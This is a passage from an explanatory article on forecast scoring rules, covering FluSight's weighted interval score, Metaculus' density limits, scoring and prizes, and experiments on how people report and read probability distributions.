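where the sum runs over the eleven intervals. For each interval, α is the probability outside it and "miss" is the distance by which the outcome falls outside, or zero if it falls inside. The score is proper and approximates the CRPS. With only a median, it reduces to the absolute error.

FluSight later adopted this score too. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* uses it to compare forecasts of weekly hospital admissions.

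The log score cannot be calculated from quantiles alone, so the change also altered how much the contest's ranking depends on rare outcomes. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count whose outcome is 190. One has mean 60 and standard deviation 31, and the other has mean 80 and standard deviation 27. Lower is better on both scores. The wider forecast has the better log score, 9.37 against 9.69, because it gives the outcome a little more probability. The narrower forecast has the better weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3, because its quantiles lie closer to 190. The weighted interval scores are from a correction by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022).

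The influenza rules thus first rewarded gaps and spikes, then penalised false ones, and finally ignored any detail between the quantiles. Two densities with the same 23 quantiles always receive the same weighted interval score, even if one is a smooth curve and the other a row of spikes, so the score cannot be used to choose between them.

### Metaculus limits how low and high a density can go

Metaculus is an online platform where thousands of people forecast public questions. For a numeric question, they submit a density over a fixed range and, if the outcome could fall outside it, the probability of an outcome below or above the range. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the scores come from the log of the density at the outcome. An outcome outside the range counts as a yes-or-no event, so only the total probability on that side matters.

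The platform measures density relative to the width of the range, so a flat forecast has a density of about 1. It adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every forecast to prevent infinite penalties. It also limits how sharp a density can be. The resulting densities range from 0.01 to about 35.

The platform converts differences in log score to points by multiplying them by a constant. Its Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question, and the highest possible Peer score on a numeric question is 408. Since ln(35/0.01) is 8.16, a difference of 1 in log score must be worth 50 points, so a forecast that gives the outcome twice the density of another scores about 35 points more.

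Suppose a question asks for tomorrow's maximum temperature, with a range from −10°C to 30°C. In degrees, the lowest density is 0.00025 and the highest is about 0.875. The forecaster believes the normal distribution with mean 8°C and standard deviation 1°C, which has a peak of 0.40, so the upper limit does not matter. The uniform layer does, slightly. If it takes up 1% of the probability, the score applies to

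0.99 × reported density + 0.01 × flat density.

To make this mixture match their belief, the forecaster has to subtract the layer before reporting. More than about 3.8°C from the centre, the layer alone exceeds the believed density, so the best report there is zero. Metaculus advises people to predict exactly what they believe. In practice this is good advice, because by our calculation the altered report improves the expected log score by only about 0.0001, or less than a hundredth of a point.

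The upper limit has a larger effect on confident forecasters. It restricts a normal curve once the standard deviation is below about 1.1% of the range, which is 0.46°C here. If a forecaster an hour before the maximum has a standard deviation of 0.2°C, the believed density peaks at 2.0, more than twice the limit. The best permitted density is flat at 0.875 for half a degree on either side of the centre, which covers about 87% of the probability. The rest goes into the tails, which hold ten times as much as the forecaster believes they should. The expected score is 0.34, or 17 points, worse than it would be without the limit. Such a loss is more likely when the question writer sets a very wide range.

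### What roughness costs on Metaculus

Both limits would allow the rippled forecast from the earlier sections, whose highest density is 0.72. If tomorrow's temperature follows the smooth normal curve, the ripple worsens the log score by 0.223, which is 11 points. The average score relative to a flat forecast on numeric questions was 13 points in November 2023, and the median Peer score was 3. A ripple this deep would therefore remove most of a typical forecaster's advantage over a flat forecast. A ripple a quarter as deep would lower the score by only half a point.

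The floor does help forecasters who leave gaps. Without it, the comb from the section on sharpness has an infinite expected penalty if temperatures are actually spread evenly over 6–10°C. On Metaculus, its expected score would be 3.1 (about 155 points) worse than that of an even forecast, which is still a huge loss.

Spikes on recurring values are a separate problem. With the normal forecast above, a spike at 8°C that reaches the upper limit improves the log score by at most ln(0.875/0.40) = 0.78 if the outcome lands on it. But the height limit does not stop a forecaster from making the spike so narrow that it uses hardly any probability. How little probability a spike needs depends on how finely the platform records the density. For questions with a discrete set of answers, Metaculus scores probabilities instead of densities, which removes the incentive to add spikes.

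Combining forecasts can also create roughness. Suppose two forecasters report normal distributions with means of 7.5°C and 8.5°C, each with a standard deviation of 1°C, and a third reports a normal distribution with a mean of 8°C and a standard deviation of 3°C. If a platform takes the median of the three CDFs at each temperature, the combined CDF matches the first forecaster's up to 7.25°C, the third's from there to 8.75°C, and the second's above that. The density drops from 0.39 to 0.13 at the first switch and jumps back to 0.39 at the second. The combined density therefore has two peaks, although each forecaster's has only one. Averaging the three densities instead would give a smooth curve with one peak. With hundreds of forecasters, the jumps are usually much smaller.

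### The community forecast on AI questions

Metaculus compared two combined forecasts on its questions about artificial intelligence. The community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus prediction gives more weight to people with good records, then makes the result more extreme because groups tend to be too cautious. The analysis covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numeric ones. For the numeric questions, Metaculus rescaled each range to 0–1 before computing the CRPS.

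| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, numeric questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| 50%, or a flat distribution | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus prediction, the more elaborate method, did better than the community prediction on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on numeric ones. On the numeric questions, the log score was 0.969 for the community prediction and 0.842 for the Metaculus prediction. The platform's track record page reported log scores as rewards, with higher being better, so the community prediction was ahead under both scores. A reader commenting on the analysis took the higher number to be worse and thought the log score reversed the ranking.

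A Metaculus researcher said the two were roughly on par by CRPS but differed more clearly by log score, and attributed this to overconfidence. On the numeric AI questions with the worst scores, the community prediction was already too narrow, and making it more extreme worsened the problem. CRPS on a range from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1, so once a forecast has missed badly, narrowing it further adds little to its CRPS penalty but can add much more to its log score penalty. This explanation is about the width of the forecasts, and the comparison provides no evidence about their roughness.

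In the same discussion, the researcher said that local scores such as the log score have more appealing theoretical properties but probably add noise in practice. Jagged densities would add to that noise. In the researcher's experience, most forecasters also find local scores less intuitive.

### Prizes and boldness

Metaculus awards tournament prizes in proportion to the square of a forecaster's total Peer score. Forecasters with a negative total receive nothing. Metaculus describes the method as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. The required number depends on the forecaster's skill. The expected value of the squared total is the square of its mean plus its variance. Over n questions, the squared mean grows with n² and the variance grows with n, so the variance matters less as n increases.

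Suppose a forecaster's score on each question has a standard deviation of 50 points. The squared mean of the total score exceeds its variance after seven questions for someone who averages 20 points, but only after about 280 for someone who averages 3. In shorter tournaments, a forecaster with a small advantage may be able to raise the expected prize by reporting narrower distributions than they believe, because the added variance raises it more than the small loss in average score lowers it. This incentive towards false confidence is weaker than when only first place wins a prize.

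### Who enters, and under which rules

People choose whether to enter a forecasting contest, so its results describe only those who entered. In 2021–22, 6 of 23 FluSight models beat a simple baseline, and in 2022–23, 12 of 18 did. The improvement could be due to better methods, weaker teams dropping out or an easier season. On Metaculus, people also choose which questions to answer and when to update their forecasts, and the Peer score compares them only with others who answered the same question.

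A simple comparison of FluSight's results before and after it changed its scoring rule cannot isolate the rule's effect either. Between the last season with the multibin score and the first of these two seasons, FluSight also changed the forecast format and the quantity to be forecast, and the pandemic disrupted the usual pattern of influenza.

Bracher's rescoring avoids this problem because it changes only the reported shape and keeps the forecasts and outcomes the same. Researchers could test whether the multibin score influenced behaviour by comparing the forecasts that the same teams submitted in 2018–19 and 2019–20, when they still reported probabilities for bins. If teams had tuned their methods to the old score, their distributions should have become wider relative to their errors after the score changed, and any regular gaps should have disappeared.

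## Experiments on how people report and read distributions

In a laboratory, experimenters can test whether people report honestly by telling them the correct probability and checking whether they report it. Contest records don't allow this test, because nobody knows what the forecasters believed. Other experiments test how accurately people enter a whole distribution on a screen, and how accurately they read one.

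### A proper score paid as a chance of winning

Paying people by Brier's rule makes honesty best only for those who value money linearly. The binarised scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published in 2013, avoids this problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. If a participant reports probability q for an event, the chance of winning is

1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens, and 1 − q² if it does not.

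The experimenter can run this with two random numbers between 0 and 1. The participant wins if the event happens and the report is above the smaller number, or if it does not happen and the report is below the larger one.

Reporting q instead of a believed probability p lowers the overall chance of winning by (p − q)², the same penalty as under Brier's rule. People receive either the prize or nothing, so their attitudes to risk should not matter. Anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should report p, provided they weigh the two chances correctly.

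Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule on students in Pittsburgh. A computer chose a red or a blue urn at random, and the students knew the chance of red, such as 3 in 10. Their first task was to report that chance. The prize was $8, and the researchers told everyone that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning it. Groups of about 60 students received different amounts of further detail about the payment. The table shows the share of reports that differed from the stated chance.

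| Detail about the payment | All reports | True chance 50% | True chance 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning shown for every report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Description of the rule in words | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| None | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Showing the numbers nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Another group started without the numbers but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

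Most of the extra false reports erred towards 50%. If the true chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue. A report of 70% wins 91% and 51% of the time. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, but giving up 5 percentage points on red to gain 15 on blue looks attractive. One student explained that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up. Students who were more averse to risk in a separate test were no more likely to shift their reports towards 50%.

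False reports also cost little money. The average one was wrong by about 17 points, and by our calculation an error of that size reduces expected winnings by 22 cents.

Other methods have the same problem as the binarised rule. When Danz and colleagues paid by the ordinary quadratic rule, showing participants the incentives raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2% for true chances other than 50%. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that showing the incentives also increased false reports under another method, BDM. A review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

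This does not justify returning to improper scores. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proper rules outperformed improper ones, which outperformed asking without payment. The results suggest keeping the proper score, telling people that honesty gives them the best chance, and showing the formula to those who ask. Of the 60 students who received no details, only one asked. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding incentives that are supposed to motivate people, and suggest asking coarser questions instead, such as which outcome is most likely.

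The urn task concerns a single probability, but a second experiment came closer to a whole distribution. Participants did sums against three rivals, then gave the probabilities that they had finished first, second, third and fourth. When they were not given payment details, men put the probability of first place 15 percentage points higher than women did, after adjusting for performance. With details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant, because the men's reports had moved towards the centre. If forecasts of a number suffer from the same bias, they will probably be too wide, but these results give no reason to expect them to be jagged.

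### Entry tools and the shapes they produce

People may also misreport a distribution because the form is hard to fill in. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, controlled what each participant saw and so knew the correct answer. One group built a distribution on a screen by placing 100 balls in bins. According to *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization* (2019), this method reproduced the distribution more accurately than asking for its quantiles. Hu (2020) compared a similar tool with sliders in four studies and recommends the tool because it was more accurate.

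An experiment in June 2022 shows more directly how the tool affects the shape of the distribution people report. Its 372 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each used one of four tools to copy 24 distributions, with 15 or 45 seconds for each. The first tool let users draw the outline as points joined by lines. The second had a slider for each bin, and the third asked for typed numbers. The fourth imitated Metaculus, with three handles that moved, widened and skewed a bell curve.

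Drawing was the most accurate method overall, by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, but it was no better than sliders for copying a deliberately noisy shape, where each bin has to be set separately.

The participants then forecast the maximum temperature in New York two weeks later, using 31 bins. Some of them did not touch the tool, and the last column excludes them.

| Tool | Left untouched | Put all the probability in one bin |
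|---|---|---|
| Points and lines | 3.2% | 0% |
| A slider for each bin | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Typed numbers | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Three handles | 19.6% | 0% |

The average forecast was smooth for people who drew an outline, but had many sharp peaks for those who used sliders or typed numbers. The groups had no obvious reason to hold different beliefs about the weather, so most of the roughness probably came from having to fill in 31 bins.

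The people who drew an outline also had better average quadratic and spherical scores than each of the other groups. The quadratic score penalizes false certainty severely here. Putting all the probability in one wrong bin gives a penalty of 1, while spreading it evenly over all 31 bins gives a penalty of −0.03. However, the slider group's average forecast temperature was almost exactly right because large individual errors cancelled out, while the drawing group's was too high. The forecasts were unpaid and concerned a single day, so they are better evidence about shape than about accuracy.

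Other tools let people report only smooth densities. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025) gave forecasters three sliders to set the centre, left width and right width of a bell-shaped logistic density, and let them combine up to five such densities. The tool in *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) has two sliders and offers only beta distributions, which cover a bounded range, and it excludes those with two peaks. In *PriorWeaver* (2025), people sketch a histogram and then choose from smooth curves that the software fits to it.

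A smooth density from such a tool, like a curve fitted to a survey histogram, is no evidence that the person had a smooth distribution in mind. If the original sketch is saved with the fitted curve, an evaluator can check whether the fit removed a second peak.

### Reading the chance of catching a bus

Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, tested how well people read probabilities from small charts on a phone. Nearly all of the 541 participants already used a bus-tracking app. In one scenario they had to decide whether there was time to get coffee, and estimated the chance that the bus would arrive within ten minutes. Each participant used four displays:

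- a density curve,
- a quantile dot plot with 20 dots, each worth 5% of the probability,
- a quantile dot plot with 100 dots, and
- a row of 50 thin stripes, packed more closely where arrival was more likely.

Estimates were slightly too high on average, by similar amounts for every display, but their spread differed more between displays. When the true probability was 50%, estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with the density curve or 100 dots, and 16 with stripes. Estimates from the density curve varied about 1.15 times as much as those from the 20 dots (95% interval 1.04 to 1.26).

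Kay and colleagues think that 20 dots worked best because people can recognise a group of up to about five at a glance but don't want to count 100. The blog post *Subtleties of discretized density plots* similarly argues that dots replace error-prone judgments of area with simpler ones.

People were also more confident with 20 dots, the only display on which more confident answers tended to be more accurate, although the correlation was weak. But they found the dots much less attractive than the density curve, rating them 43 out of 100 against 66. They rated every display except the stripes at about 60 for ease of use. The density curve was therefore the most popular display and only slightly harder to read precisely.

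The rippled temperature forecast's CDF is wrong by at most 3 percentage points, about a quarter of the typical spread in what people read off a density curve. If the rippled and smooth forecasts were each plotted with 20 dots, the number of dots below any temperature would differ by at most one. For someone who wants to know the chance of a temperature below 9°C, misreading the chart would cause a larger error than using the rippled forecast.

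Accurate reading matters mainly if it improves decisions. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) paid participants according to how well they chose when to catch a bus. With a quantile dotplot of 50 dots, participants' expected payoff was 97% of the best possible, 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted time. Each person's payoffs also varied less, with a standard deviation of 3 points, compared with 7 for the single time. CDF plots did nearly as well. Text giving a probability did worse, and its results depended on which probability it gave.

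CDF plots and dot plots lose fine detail, but that did little harm in this experiment, because deciding when to leave depends on the chance that the bus comes before a given time. The experiment is weaker evidence about decisions that depend on the probability of a narrow range of outcomes.

### Charts that hide a fault

The same loss of detail is a drawback for someone checking data. Correll, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Looks Good To Me*, showed people screens of 20 small charts. Nineteen charts each showed 50 random values from a normal distribution, and one had a fault affecting 10, 15 or 20 of its values. The fault was a gap, a cluster of outliers, or a spike of identical values. Participants knew which kind to look for, and guessing would have picked the faulty chart 5% of the time. The analysis covers 30 people, who each judged 81 screens.

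| Fault | Density plot | Dot plot | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 44% | 47% | 26% |
| Outliers | 64% | 42% | 40% |
| Spike | 63% | 56% | 57% |

We calculated the figures for spikes from the averages that Correll and colleagues report. Here each dot marks one value, and all the dots lie on a single line, unlike the stacked dots in the bus experiments.

A chart's settings mattered as much as its type. A common rule for histograms, Sturges' rule, gives seven bins for 50 values. People found the gap 7% of the time with seven bins, hardly better than guessing, and 36% of the time with 14. A wide bin that covers a gap usually contains values too, so its bar is only a little shorter than expected.

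Density plots had the same weakness with spikes. The widest of the three bandwidths, set by Silverman's rule, was 0.07 for data with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the narrowest was a quarter of that. If ten of the 50 values are identical, we calculate that the narrowest bandwidth turns them into a bump more than twice as high as the rest of the curve. The widest makes the bump four times as broad as the narrowest does and only 0.6 times as high as the rest of the curve, so near the centre it merges into the main hump. In one example with this many repeated values, 35% of participants picked the right chart from oversmoothed density plots, compared with 85% from dot plots with faint dots.

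However, the widest bandwidth worked best for finding outliers. It turned a distant cluster into a broad lump but smoothed the occasional extreme value in the other charts into the tail. So no single bandwidth was best for finding every fault.

People would probably miss more faults in practice, because nobody would tell them that one was present or what to look for. But the participants were not experts and knew nothing about the data. Someone who knows that a thermometer records whole degrees might look for spikes without prompting.

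### Smooth and rough densities with the same intervals

None of these experiments compared a smooth density with a jagged one that has the same intervals, so they do not show which of the two people would trust more or read more accurately. In the bus experiments, every display came from a smooth forecast, and only the drawing changed. Correll and colleagues changed both the data and the smoothing, but they asked people to find faults, not to estimate probabilities.

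Newburger and Elmqvist (2022) asked members of the public whether two samples, shown as fitted normal curves, histograms, dot plots, strip plots or box plots, came from the same population. People were more accurate with the fitted curves, although the researchers had expected the more detailed charts to help. A fitted normal curve shows only the mean and the spread, so this result cannot separate the effect of smoothness from the effect of having less to look at.

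A simple, direct test would show half the participants the smooth normal forecast for tomorrow's temperature and the other half the rippled one, then ask both groups for the chance of a temperature above 10°C. The correct answers are nearly the same, so any large difference in reading error would come from the appearance of the curve. Asking people how much they would bet on each forecast would measure trust separately. The experimenters could then repeat the test with outcomes drawn from the rippled distribution to see whether people trust the smooth curve even when it is the worse forecast.

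Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to choose a chart to suit the reader's task. A smooth curve or a plot with a few dots suits a reader who needs a probability quickly. A reader who is checking the forecast also needs to see the unsmoothed density or the individual values, because smoothing may have hidden a fault. Correll and colleagues suggest serving both purposes with a density curve that has faint marks inside it for individual values, but they did not test it.
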